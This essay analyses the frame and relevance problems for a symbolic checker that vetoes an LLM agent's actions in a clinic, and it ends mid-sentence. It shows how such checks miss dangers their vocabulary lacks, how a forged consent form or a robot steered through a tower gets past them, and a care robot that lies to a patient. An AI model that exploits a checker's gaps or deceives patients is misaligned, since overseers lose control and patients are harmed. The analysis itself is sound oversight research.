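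Backup software presents this choice. Suppose the clinic's disk holds this year's version of folder F and the backup holds last year's. The constraint is that only one folder can occupy a given path. It yields an indirect effect if restoring last year's F replaces this year's, and a hidden precondition if the software refuses because the path is taken. Some real programs replace the folder, some refuse, and some ask the user.

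This difference determines whether the allergy lists of patients who registered this year survive. If the model treats the constraint as a precondition but the software actually overwrites, the clinic's checker will still block the call, because it rejects any action whose precondition fails. A more relaxed checker might allow the call on the assumption that the tool will reject it, and the lists would be lost. With the opposite mistake, the predicted state includes a restored copy of last year's folder that isn't on the disk, and a later deletion may then look safe.

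Ginsberg and Smith have the model's author make the choice, by designating for each action the constraints that can block it. To test an action, the program

1. sets the designated constraints aside,
2. works out the next state, including the indirect effects that follow from the other constraints, and
3. rules the action out if the next state violates any constraint that it set aside.

Suppose a rod joins blocks A and B. A can now move to B's place, because B moves with it, unless a third block stands behind B. A list of explicit conditions would need a new exception for each arrangement, while the single constraint that two blocks cannot be in the same place gives the right answer every time. In the clinic, one constraint on disk capacity could cover every tool that writes files. When an action turns out to be possible, the test also adds almost no computation beyond what is needed to work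 out the action's result.

In *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, Winslett (1988) objected that Ginsberg and Smith's way of computing the next state fails on the frame, ramification and qualification problems, apparently because it confuses the state of the world with a description of that state. This is a serious fault in the computation, but it does not refute the main idea, since Ginsberg and Smith had said that other constraint-based methods could use the same test. Thielscher made the more fundamental objection that a condition derived from a constraint is an ordinary precondition, which a correct plan must prove, while McCarthy's problem was about conditions that people reasonably assume without proof.

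Later logics still leave the author to choose whether a constraint gives an action a further effect or rules the action out. In McCain and Turner's causal theory, if the author includes a causal rule that a restoration removes whatever was at the path, the loss is an effect of the restoration. If the author states the constraint without any such rule, the restoration would imply a change that nothing causes, so the theory makes the restoration impossible.

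Sharafi and Shahbazi proved a result that isolates this gap in temporal knowledge graphs, which combine facts that events change over time with general definitions and constraints. Suppose that nothing can be both A and B, that an object is A, and that an action makes it B. The system detects only that the new state is inconsistent. Replacing A with B and refusing the action are both compatible with the constraints, so the choice has to come from a domain policy. An author who wants replacement adds the deletion of A to the action's rule. A stronger reasoner wouldn't help, because the model doesn't contain the information needed to choose. For the clinic, the policy should come from the backup software's manual or, better, from testing the software on a folder that nobody needs.

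### Failure rates

A default assumption treats the chance of unusual trouble as zero or, in McCarthy's terms, infinitesimal. A thousand infinitesimal chances still add up to an infinitesimal one, so a plan that depends on a thousand restorations gets the same approval as a plan that depends on one. If one restoration in 200 fails, the longer plan will have five failures on average.

Actual probabilities would correct this. Suppose the checker has proved that a plan keeps Rule A provided that every restoration in it works, and that the rest of the model is accurate. Then

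```
P(the plan breaks Rule A)  ≤  P(some restoration fails)  ≤  sum of the separate failure probabilities
```

If each restoration has a 1 in 200 chance of failing, a plan with ten restorations has at most a 5% chance of breaking the rule. This bound holds even if the failures are correlated, as they will be when ten folders share a corrupt archive.

McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace defaults, because people settle on the normal interpretation of a story before they consider bridges or sea monsters. They therefore never set up the space of possibilities to which probabilities would apply. He later conceded that ordinary probabilities would be fine "if we had the numbers". Nobody has them for a story about cannibals, but a clinic that tests its backups every month has them for backup failures. A measured failure rate also includes failures from causes that nobody had imagined,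 which no list can cover. But the rate is a poor guide when a licence will lapse for the first time next month, and it is useless against an attacker who can choose when the backup fails.

### Does an endless list rule out a guarantee?

The conditions for an action to succeed in the real world are endless, so no program can verify them all. Symbolic checks may still be able to guarantee that an agent keeps a rule, because keeping a rule often doesn't require the action to succeed.

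Rule B forbids sending a record without consent. If Ms Lindqvist has not consented, the checker blocks the message, and the countless other things that might have stopped its delivery are irrelevant. If she has consented but the mail server is down, the insurer receives nothing, but nobody has broken Rule B.

The plan to restore F and delete G depends on the restoration succeeding, but the checker can handle that without knowing why a restoration might fail. It can consider two outcomes for each action, the listed effects and no change. Only one of the four combinations leaves Ms Lindqvist without a readable list, the one in which the restoration does nothing and the deletion works. A checker that required every combination to be safe would therefore reject the plan. The agent could still restore F, open the list to check that it is readable, and only then propose to delete G. This adds a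 step, and the checker will reject some plans that would have worked, but nobody has to list every cause of failure.

That reasoning assumes that a failed action leaves the world as it was. Thielscher distinguishes strong qualifications, which make an action impossible, from weak ones, where the action happens but doesn't have its usual effects. The robot may drop the block, or the tower may collapse under it. He also allows for accidents, which are failures that won't recur on another attempt. Weak qualifications are the dangerous ones for a checker. A restoration may create F with an unreadable file inside, so the folder's contents look normal when listed. The software may clear the destination first and run out of disk space halfway through. A message may reach the wrong person because the address now belongs to someone else.

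Formal models tend to leave out these outcomes. In a PDDL-like entry, either the precondition holds and the listed effects follow, or it fails and the action doesn't take place. Ginsberg and Smith define the result of a blocked action as the unchanged state, and they admit that a constraint gives no indication of what would happen if someone tried the action anyway. For example, block A might stop when it hits B, push B along, or damage it.

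When a failure could do harm, the endless list of conditions counts against a guarantee unless something limits the damage. That limit can work without a list of possible causes. For example, if the operating system denies the agent's account permission to overwrite or remove existing folders during a restoration, a failed restoration can't destroy them through that account, whatever made it fail.

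An action that fails without changing anything is harmless only if the existing state was acceptable. If the last copy of a patient's allergy list is already gone and the patient is in surgery, a restoration that only returns an error doesn't help. Nobody can guarantee Rule A as literally stated, because a burst pipe over the server room could break it while the agent was idle. A checker can aim to guarantee only that the agent's own calls never remove the last readable copy.

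### Closed and open settings

The qualification problem is much milder where people have built the environment to exclude surprises. Thielscher contrasts the open world with the artificial space where Shakey, an early robot, pushed regular blocks around and nothing else interfered. Shakey's success showed that a robot could plan ahead and act on its plans, but not that the same models would work in a busy building.

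Many software tools resemble Shakey's rooms in that their conditions can be listed. A booking system's code tests a definite set of conditions before it accepts a cancellation, and an engineer can copy them from the code into the checker's model. A database transaction makes either all its changes or none, so a crash halfway through leaves the records as they were, even if nobody foresaw the cause. If the check and the action happen inside the same transaction, with the relevant records locked, other users can't change those records in between. For tools like these, engineers can realistically aim to list every condition for acceptance, and most failures leave the world unchanged.

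The code enforces only what its programmers put into it. Permission is a separate matter and also has open-ended exceptions, such as a medical emergency in which nobody can ask for consent. An update may also change the conditions without anyone changing the model.

A single agent usually acts both on systems its operator can specify and test and on systems outside the operator's control. `delete` acts on the clinic's file system, whose behaviour the clinic can specify and test. `send` needs a well-formed address and an existing record, and the mail software can report an error if either is missing. After the message is sent, what happens to it depends on the insurer's servers and staff. If someone there forwards Ms Lindqvist's record to the wrong department, the clinic's software will still show it as delivered.

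## Deciding which facts the model must contain

Three years ago Ms Lindqvist signed a form that lets the clinic share her record with her husband. She has since left him and moved to an address he doesn't know, and a letter from a women's refuge, filed with her correspondence, explains why. She forgot about the form, so she never withdrew her consent. Her husband now asks the clinic for a copy of her record, which contains the new address, and the agent proposes `send(record, husband)`. The checker finds the record in an existing folder, finds `consented` in the state, derives that every allergy list stays readable, and permits the call.

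Every fact in the formal state is true, and the mail software does what the model predicts. Sending the record doesn't break Rule B as written, so approving it isn't strictly a false permit. But the world model has no fluent for a person whom a patient is hiding from, so no rule can mention such a person, and the checker doesn't flag the action. The general difficulty is the relevance problem, which is how a reasoner determines which facts bear on a situation.

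### Dennett's robots

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the frame problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but did not infer that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. Its bomb explodes while it is still adding to the list of implications to ignore.

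R1 missed a ramification that a causal rule, that things on a wagon move with it, would have let it infer. The later robots have all the rules they need but can't find the useful conclusion among the useless ones. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky's point that axioms about relevance make this worse in ordinary logic, where a new axiom can only add theorems. Better information wouldn't help either, because R1D1 might know that the bomb has a 0.997 probability of staying on the wagon and still not find that figure in time among thousands of others.

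McCarthy's *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985) objects that Dennett uses "frame problem" for something more general than the problem McCarthy and Hayes had named. Dennett admits to borrowing the term and defends his broader use by arguing that a solution to the narrow problem may only move a deeper difficulty elsewhere.

Reiter's method for the logical frame problem provides an axiom for each fluent on a finished list of 50, but it doesn't help decide whether the list should include others.

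The clinic's checker won't get stuck on irrelevant facts as R1D1 did, because its rules determine where to look. A program can start with the fluents in Rule A, add every fluent that a law, an effect or a precondition connects to them, and repeat until it finds nothing new. This yields the readable lists, the folders, their contents and the backup, but not the colour of the walls. Relevance is therefore easy to determine within a fixed model and a fixed set of rules. But the program can follow only connections that have been written down, and nobody has written one between Rule B and the reason Ms Lindqvist moved.

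### Anything could be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that no list of connections could be enough. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* describes a module as a special-purpose computer that can use only its own database and its current input. Much of perception works this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Deciding what to believe, however, can draw on information from any domain. Fodor concluded, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that anything could be relevant to the consequences of an action, just as anything could be relevant to a scientific theory.

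The clinic's checker is a module in Fodor's sense, because it can't use information held elsewhere in the system. Even if the agent has read the refuge's letter, the checker will permit the call, just as people still see the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal after learning that they are equal. Isolation keeps wishes from distorting perception, which Fodor notes would get animals killed, and it keeps a planted note from affecting the checker. But it also keeps the checker from using the letter.

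Fodor also had an argument about vocabulary. Call a particle a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on:

```
fridgeon(x)  ≡  particle(x) ∧ on(fodors_fridge)
```

If being a fridgeon counts as a property, switching off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. The law of inertia relies on the observation that most actions leave most things unchanged, which is then no longer obviously true. Logic can easily represent fridgeons, as the one-line definition shows, but it provides no reason to leave them out.

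Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, suggest that nothing further follows from a particle's being a fridgeon. Refrigerated food, by contrast, keeps longer and tastes different, and those facts have further consequences. Checking whether anything further follows from a fact is a good way to remove irrelevant fluents from the clinic's model. It is less useful for finding missing ones, because somebody has to think of a concept before asking what follows from it.

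An obvious reply to Fodor is to list the facts that matter in each kind of situation. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* recounts a dispute about this approach that used betting on racehorses as the example. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that a bettor considers the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's history, all of which change from race to race. Minsky answered that a programmer could give those factors to a robot. The robot could then use the listed factors, but it would not account for an unlisted one, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the owner that morning.

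The context also determines which facts belong on the list. Taking a cup from a cupboard matters to someone making tea because the cup can now be filled, and to someone cleaning the cupboard because the shelf underneath is now bare. So the program has to recognise the context first. Dreyfus argued that it could do so only from features it had already selected as relevant, and that selecting those features would require a broader context, leading to "a regress of contexts".

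In the clinic, a designer might define a context called "patient at risk from a relative", in which addresses become sensitive. The extractor would then have to recognise that context, perhaps from a new address, a changed surname and a request not to ring the old number, though one would expect the same details from a patient who has just got married.

### Reasoners who miss things

The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied that people also often fail to foresee a consequence even when they have all the information they need, as novice chess players do, and still manage well enough. Most symbolic programs likewise get by with a convention like that of STRIPS, which McDermott calls the "sleeping dog" strategy.

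Sperber and Wilson similarly argue that people never consider all the relevant evidence, so Fodor is trying to explain an ability that people don't have. In their example, someone planning dinner for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso buco, so they buy veal. They don't recall her once saying that good veal is impossible to find. In Sperber and Wilson's theory, information is more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. People begin with whatever comes to mind most easily and put in less effort as the returns diminish. Sperber and Wilson accept that such a mind will abandon some lines of thought "with great hidden potential".

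Fodor replied that pointing to human limits does not answer the original question, because a reasoner that ignores most of what it knows still needs some way to decide what to ignore. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of the mind, but it matters less to an engineer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that it does not apply to AI research aimed only at building useful programs.

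Supporters of a symbolic check want a useful program that also comes with a guarantee. Pointing out that people also miss things doesn't help establish a guarantee, but it is a decent argument for using the checker anyway, since a receptionist might also have sent the record. The checker can only veto actions, so when it has no term for a danger, the agent can still notice the danger and refuse to act. The clinic is then no worse off than it would be without a check, unless the staff or the agent treat a permit as evidence that the danger has been considered.

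### False values and missing terms

When the extractor misreads a consent letter, the state contains a false value. A second reader can correct it by comparing the entry with the letter, or someone can phone the patient. A missing fact can also be detected when a rule depends on it, and in that case the system of Sankar and colleagues denies the call.

A missing term is harder to deal with. Let w₁ be the real situation, and let w₂ be one in which the couple live happily together and the husband is collecting the record because his wife asked him to. Write m(w) for the formal state that a perfectly accurate extractor produces from situation w. The two states are identical, because the vocabulary has no term for the difference, and the verdict depends only on the state and the proposed action *a*:

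```
m(w₁) = m(w₂)   implies   verdict(m(w₁), a) = verdict(m(w₂), a)
```

The checker must either permit sending the record in both w₁ and w₂ or block it in both. Since sending it is dangerous in w₁ and fine in w₂, the checker will be wrong in one of them. Neither better extraction nor more rules in the same vocabulary will let it distinguish w₁ from w₂.

This kind of gap also takes longer to discover through experience than an unlisted precondition. When `restore` fails, technicians at least get an error message. When `send` delivers the record to the husband, its effects match its entry exactly, so even the monitor of He and colleagues would detect nothing wrong. The clinic may learn what its model lacked only after the husband has found her.

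Someone who knows the model's vocabulary can also exploit its gaps. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot in a room of soda-can towers with a single ethical rule, that it must not knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the tower. A programmer can add a rule about going straight, but then has to account for a neighbouring tower that might topple into the red one. The operator can also claim that the owner has given the tower away. Similarly, a husband who knew that the checker looks only for a signed form could get past it by sending one.

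### Which features matter morally

Knowing everything that `send` does to the clinic's computers wouldn't settle whether this message is acceptable. The insurer and the husband would each receive a copy of the same file, but one of these disclosures is wrong because of the history between two people. The relevance problem therefore has a moral form, which is how to determine which features of a situation affect whether an action is right.

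Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell Us About Moral Normativity?* that the frame problem supports the view that exceptionless general principles can't fully capture morality, and that people can master morality without them. Cognitive scientists often describe thinking as computation, in which a mind transforms representations according to rules that a programmer could write down. People manage to judge what is relevant, but researchers have long struggled to explain in those terms how they do it.

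This is close to moral particularism, on which a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. Knowing a patient intimately is usually a reason to trust someone with her record, but it is part of what makes Ms Lindqvist's husband dangerous.

One can accept the psychology and still doubt the conclusion about morality. A complete set of moral principles might exist even if nobody uses it to make judgements, just as equations of motion exist even though people catch balls without solving them. The existence of such a set wouldn't help the designer of a checker much, because somebody would still have to write the principles down, along with a term for every feature they mention.

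*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that most human values are implicit, which is a reason to expect omissions from the model. People don't notice that they rely on these values and can't state them fully enough for a programmer. Even someone buying an ordinary product weighs its price, safety, reliability, looks, bulk and other criteria, and can't list them all. A clinic is better placed than this suggests, since confidentiality law, professional codes and old complaints already record many features that turned out to matter. However, these sources cover only the dangers that somebody has already met.

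### Do language models sidestep the problem?

Heylighen is optimistic about language models. Heylighen's paper presents the frame problem as an explosion of possibilities. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. No computer could examine them all. A language model instead predicts a few plausible next words at a time, giving more weight to the parts of the conversation that matter most for the prediction.

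It can do this, Heylighen argues, because it learned from text by people who had already selected what was worth mentioning and who mostly wrote what their readers would find acceptable. The model therefore learned relevance and values along with facts. This is how language models avoid the problem that paralysed older symbolic programs.

The argument plausibly explains why a language model doesn't freeze like R2D1, but it is a weaker reason to think the model won't overlook something, as R1 did. People also leave out of their writing whatever they take for granted, so important facts may rarely appear in text. Still, the practical difference from older programs is large. A good language model that reads the husband's request next to the refuge's letter will quite likely recognize the danger, even without a rule about refuges.

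The opposing view is that the problem moves to the step where somebody converts the language model's judgement into a fixed vocabulary. Briggs argued in 2012 that even a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner depends on whatever translates the world into the reasoner's inputs. An extractor that writes the clinic's world model in advance has to judge which facts will be relevant to each future request. Heylighen's own account counts against writing the world model this way. If human values are mostly implicit and depend on context, a language model may well absorb them from text, but an explicit list of fluents will lose much of what it absorbed.

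Abusive relatives are probably too easy an example, because people have written so much about them that a capable model asked to list the risks of disclosing medical records would likely include them. The greater concern is that a model will omit less familiar risks. Generated world models have differed from the reference even for simple games with known rules.

Could the extractor add terms as it needs them? After reading the refuge's letter, it could put `hiding_from(lindqvist, husband)` into the state. No rule mentions that fluent, so the verdict would stay the same. If the extractor also wrote a rule, the checker would block the call, but nobody would have reviewed the rule. A compromise is to include one catch-all fluent from the start:

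```
Rule C:  a is permitted only if not serious_concern(a)
```

People can review this rule once, and the language model sets the value of `serious_concern` for each proposed action. This seems sensible because it turns a missing term into a value that may be wrong, which a second model or a person can check against the evidence. But the proof then shows only that the checker blocks an action when the language model has set `serious_concern` to true. A theorem about the checker cannot establish that the language model will do so whenever there is a serious concern.

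So the optimistic view is more convincing about whether a language model can notice an unusual danger in front of it. But the pessimistic view seems right about the certificate, because a proof can't cover a distinction missing from its vocabulary, however well the model that chose the vocabulary understands the world.

### A benchmark from 2025

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure directly whether models can pick out the relevant facts. In the frame task, the model acts as a city guide for a visitor who wants to go to the library. The task lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, train delays, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then adjust the route when a path closes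 and the visitor decides to take a train to a museum afterwards.

The other task concerns the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning from anything besides other symbols. Oka describes an imaginary object, a "kluben", that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. Oka then asks for a story about it, the emotions it might have and the connection between its warmth and its absorption of light.

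Thirteen models answered each prompt five times, in a new session each time and without examples. ChatGPT-4o, itself one of the thirteen, then scored the answers. It gave up to ten points on each of six criteria, for a maximum of 60. On the frame task the criteria included selecting relevant information, updating the picture of the situation and finding a good route. These were the six best averages on the frame task:

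| Model | Frame task | Symbol grounding task |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |

The other seven, all small open models, averaged 19 or less on the frame task. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to have substantial answers to both problems.

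The scores are decent evidence that the larger models of early 2025 could sort a short list of facts sensibly and revise a plan, while very small ones mostly couldn't. Newer models would presumably do better. The exact numbers are less reliable. ChatGPT-4o scored the answers without a human scorer, and it may favour answers written in its own style, even though it didn't see the models' names. Four of the small models gave the same answer all five times, so repeating the prompt added no information about them. The prompt also contains no map, so it's hard to say which route is best.

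A bigger limitation for the relevance problem is that the prompt lists the facts to consider. The model only has to recognise the collapsing building as relevant among ten numbered items, rather than find it among everything else that is true of a city. In the clinic, this would be like giving the model ten facts about Ms Lindqvist, including that she is hiding from her husband. Even with the list, ChatGPT-4o was inconsistent about the item whose relevance is least clear, the windows of a distant building that suddenly start flashing. It ignored them in some answers and took them into account in others.

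Neither task requires a model to choose a vocabulary and then keep to it. A closer test would have the model write the clinic's fluents before receiving the husband's request. To test whether a model detects the danger at all, one could bury the refuge's letter in a long file and compare the model's answers with and without the letter.

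## Formal ethical rules and their exceptions

Even a checker with a term for every relevant fact about Ms Lindqvist would need rules that turn those facts into verdicts. Different rules require different information from the world model. Rule B depends on what kind of act the agent proposes and whether the patient consented, and Rule A depends on what the act brings about. Other rules depend on why the agent acts or what else it could have done.

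### Acts and outcomes

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the field back to the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepts any command to use lethal force, turns evidence about the situation into logical statements and compares them with a list of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoes any command that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. Otherwise, it looks for the weapon and firing position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

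A checker can apply a prohibition without predicting consequences, but it needs a correct description of the act. A ban on attacking civilians won't stop a machine from attacking a civilian it mistakes for a combatant. Arkin's group called the machine's ability to tell targets apart a major assumption, and their case studies supplied that information in advance. Dennis and Fisher found that the other systems they surveyed established the facts by very simple methods or got them from an oracle. This early work therefore mostly left out the job that an extractor does in an LLM agent.

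In the clinic, Rule B applies only to the tool called `send`. If `restore` returns a backed-up folder to a directory that the insurer can open, it discloses the folder's records to the insurer without triggering a consent check. A rule against "disclosing a record" would cover this case if something in the model classified the restoration as a disclosure.

Rules about outcomes don't need that classification, but they do require knowing the effects of each action, including the indirect ones. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Lab built "ethical consequence engines", which simulate a robot's possible actions and the likely movements of the people around it. The engines score each action by how close it brings the people and the robot to danger, and the robot to its goal. This is a sensible way to prevent collisions, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation would reveal threats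 to a person's autonomy, or to privacy in small groups "such as families and health workers", where a leak would hurt Ms Lindqvist.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, objected to programs whose authors simply declare that a particular action amounts to, say, intentional killing. In such a program, the author has done the moral reasoning before the program starts. Their own framework has four parts:

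- an action model, which works out what happens and carries facts forward by inertia,
- a causal model, which traces what led to what,
- a model of the Good, which evaluates events, and
- a model of the Right, which decides which actions are permissible.

The action and causal models contain no ethics, so a designer can apply utilitarian and duty-based theories to the same events and compare the verdicts.

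Someone still has to state which events violate which rights. In simplified form, the framework's rules for rights are:

```
bad(event, person, right)   ←  event involves person, and event negates right
good(event, person, right)  ←  event involves person, and no entry states that event negates right
```

An event that affects someone therefore counts as good for every right it isn't listed as violating. If the author forgets to list disclosing a hidden address as a violation of privacy, sending the record to Ms Lindqvist's husband counts as good for her privacy. When an ordinary action model omits an effect, the checker records no change, but omitting a violation here makes it record a benefit.

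### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, permits some actions with bad side effects but forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. A checker that applies it needs to know what causes what and what the agent intends. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a situation by its possible actions, their consequences, an equation for what each consequence depends on, a utility for each action and consequence, and the agent's intentions. One thing causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. An action is then permissible when

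- the act itself isn't bad,
- the agent intends no bad consequence and at least one good one,
- no bad consequence causes a good one, and
- the consequences of the action have positive total utility.

They test this on three dilemmas. In the first, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the second, a boat is sinking and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest passenger overboard. In the third, a care robot gets an old man to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. A utilitarian rule, which permits only the options with the highest total utility, permits acting in all three. Double effect forbids the lie, because the man's false belief is what gets him to exercise. But it permits throwing the passenger overboard, because in the model he would drown anyway if the boat sank, so his death is not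 a consequence of throwing him in, and his death isn't what keeps the boat afloat. Many people would want to examine that model before accepting the verdict.

A list of effects like those in PDDL doesn't contain enough information for this test. Suppose the clinic's disk is full, and the agent deletes a folder of old audit logs to make room to restore a lost allergy list. Two causal models fit the facts:

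```
Model 1:  logs_gone := delete(logs)      space_free := logs_gone
Model 2:  logs_gone := delete(logs)      space_free := delete(logs)
```

Suppose losing the logs has a utility of −1 and regaining the allergy list has a utility of 10. Under Model 1, the loss of the logs is a means to regaining the list, so double effect forbids the plan. Under Model 2, the loss is a side effect, so the plan is permissible. Both models predict the same state after the deletion, so a programmer who checks only the predicted state could write either one.

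Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a real case of this kind from their work on a smart home. A fire breaks out at night, and people can leave only if they can see. The model gave "lights on" a utility of −1 for the energy used and "people are safe" a utility of 10. The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. But the checker ruled this out because the lights being on was a slightly bad consequence that served as a means to a good one, so the house did not evacuate anyone. The designers couldn't agree on a repair. They now lean towards treating energy use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which takes it off the causal path to safety, as in Model 2.

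Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve the rules. Nobody would object to counting electricity as a small cost, but many people would miss what follows from it.

### The best available plan

A checker can test a prohibition against one action at a time, but a duty to help, or to choose the least bad option, requires comparing the alternatives. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent that chooses among plans by an ethical policy, which ranks principles by how bad it is to violate each one. The agent prefers plans with the fewest and least serious violations. In their example, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, the aircraft itself and property.

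The researchers then used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program, to try each combination of available landing sites. They confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty public road only if there was no empty field.

They proved that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". A separate planner supplies the plans, each already labelled with the principles it would violate. If the planner overlooks the empty field, the aircraft lands on the road and the theorem still holds. An LLM agent's options are much harder to list, because it could also send part of a record, phone the patient or ask a colleague. Duties also make it unsafe to err towards blocking actions, since blocking an action that a duty requires is itself a violation.

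A proof that an agent follows its ranking doesn't show that the ranking is right. Dennis and Fisher also tested a robot programmed with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They verified that it broke the third law, on protecting itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second. This is good evidence about the program, but not a reason to adopt Asimov's laws.

### GRACE

Most of these systems have fixed rules and controlled robots or simulated vehicles. GRACE, the design by Jahn and colleagues, is meant for almost any kind of AI agent, including an LLM agent, and lets people change the rules as cases come up. It has three modules and an outside authority:

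- The *moral module* reads the situation and uses explicit logic to derive which types of action are permissible.
- The *decision-making module* contains the original agent, which proposes the concrete action that best serves its goal within those types.
- The *guard* checks that the proposed action belongs to a permissible type. If it doesn't, the guard blocks it and can ask for another.
- The *moral advisor*, which may be a person, a committee or some other source of norms, objects when the agent has done something wrong and gives the reason.

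The moral module's rules follow the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons as defaults. Under each rule, a kind of fact counts in favour of a type of action. When two rules conflict, a priority order determines which one takes precedence, but the order may be incomplete.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical therapy assistant, TherapAI, which starts with two rules. Here δ1 < δ2 means that δ2 has priority:

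```
δ1:  sensitive(x)  →  protect(x)
δ2:  wish(x)       →  follow(x)          δ1 < δ2
```

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. δ1 applies because their location is sensitive information, but δ2 doesn't because they haven't expressed a wish. The moral module therefore permits the assistant only to protect the location. The assistant can't get effective help without revealing it, so it does nothing, and the guard approves because no information has leaked.

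The moral advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. Reporting was not among the permissible types, so the moral module concludes that its own rules were at fault, and adds a rule that outranks δ1:

```
δ3:  foreseeable_harm(x)  →  report(x)   δ1 < δ3
```

Later a patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene, so all three rules now apply. Reporting the risk outranks protecting the location, but neither reporting the risk nor following the patient's wish outranks the other. The moral module permits both and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which can estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention is likely to work. In the example, the decision-making module decides to call, and the guard checks, among other things, that the number is an emergency number.

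This arrangement avoids deadlock and uses the language model's judgement. But it leaves the language model to decide the hardest case, whether to override the wishes of a patient who may be suicidal. The guard would also have approved if the assistant had called nobody, as the patient wished, so its approval does not ensure that a patient in danger will get help.

### When does a call count as a report?

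Moral rules concern types of action such as "report the risk of self-harm", while an agent makes calls such as `call_number(N)`. Jahn and colleagues call the gap between them an interface problem. They borrow the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that the same movement can count as moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder.

In GRACE, a single tool call is a primitive action. A macro action is a course of events in which primitive actions and states alternate, and a macro action type is a logical formula that is true of some of these courses and false of others. Write φ for such a type. Before each call, the guard has to decide whether

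```
a ⊨ₛ φ      (action a, taken in state s, accords with type φ)
```

Checking the phone number helps, but dialling an emergency number doesn't by itself report a risk. The call may go unanswered, or the assistant may describe the patient's distress without mentioning the park. A stricter definition of reporting could require that someone able to help eventually learns both the location and the danger. The guard has to approve the call before that can happen, so it would have to allow the call provisionally and monitor the conversation. It would also need something to interpret what is said, probably another language model.

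Jahn and colleagues allow the guard to use neural components to interpret what it observes, and they acknowledge that the check may be easy and exact in some applications but "probabilistic at best" in others. If the permissible types reduce to conditions that a program can monitor, the guard may amount to an ordinary shield. In the clinic, a program can easily check whether a call deletes a folder, but not whether it exposes a patient to someone dangerous.

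The evidence for GRACE is still limited. Its designers cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. The therapy cases are worked examples on paper. The January 2026 paper leaves a full implementation to later work, along with tests of how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably agents keep to norms, and whether real human overseers can correct the system. It also leaves open how to write macro action types in a temporal logic and how to generate a guard from them. GRACE therefore makes clear where the classification has to happen, but doesn't yet provide a general method for it.

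### Exceptions to the consent rule

Suppose Ms Lindqvist arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash, and an emergency doctor there asks the clinic for her record. She has never consented to share it with this hospital and can't do so now, so the checker blocks the message under Rule B. The clinic should clearly send the record. Moral rules have a qualification problem too, because nobody can list in advance every circumstance in which a generally sound rule gives the wrong answer.

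A designer could rewrite Rule B to read "consent or emergency", and rewrite it again for the next exception. With prioritised defaults, the consent rule can stay as it is while the designer adds a stronger reason. Let *r* be the record and *x* the recipient:

```
β1:  no_consent(r, x)                      →  withhold(r, x)
β2:  unconscious ∧ needed_for_care(r, x)   →  send(r, x)         β1 < β2
```

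Both rules apply to the doctor's request, and their conclusions conflict. β2 has priority, so the checker allows the record to be sent. If the hospital calls back to say that Ms Lindqvist has woken up, β2 no longer applies and the verdict reverts to withholding the record until she agrees.

Now suppose her file contains another letter, which asks the clinic never to send her record to this hospital because her husband works there. Neither β1 nor β2 mentions such a letter, so the verdict is still to send the record. Someone has to foresee refusals of this kind and add a rule:

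```
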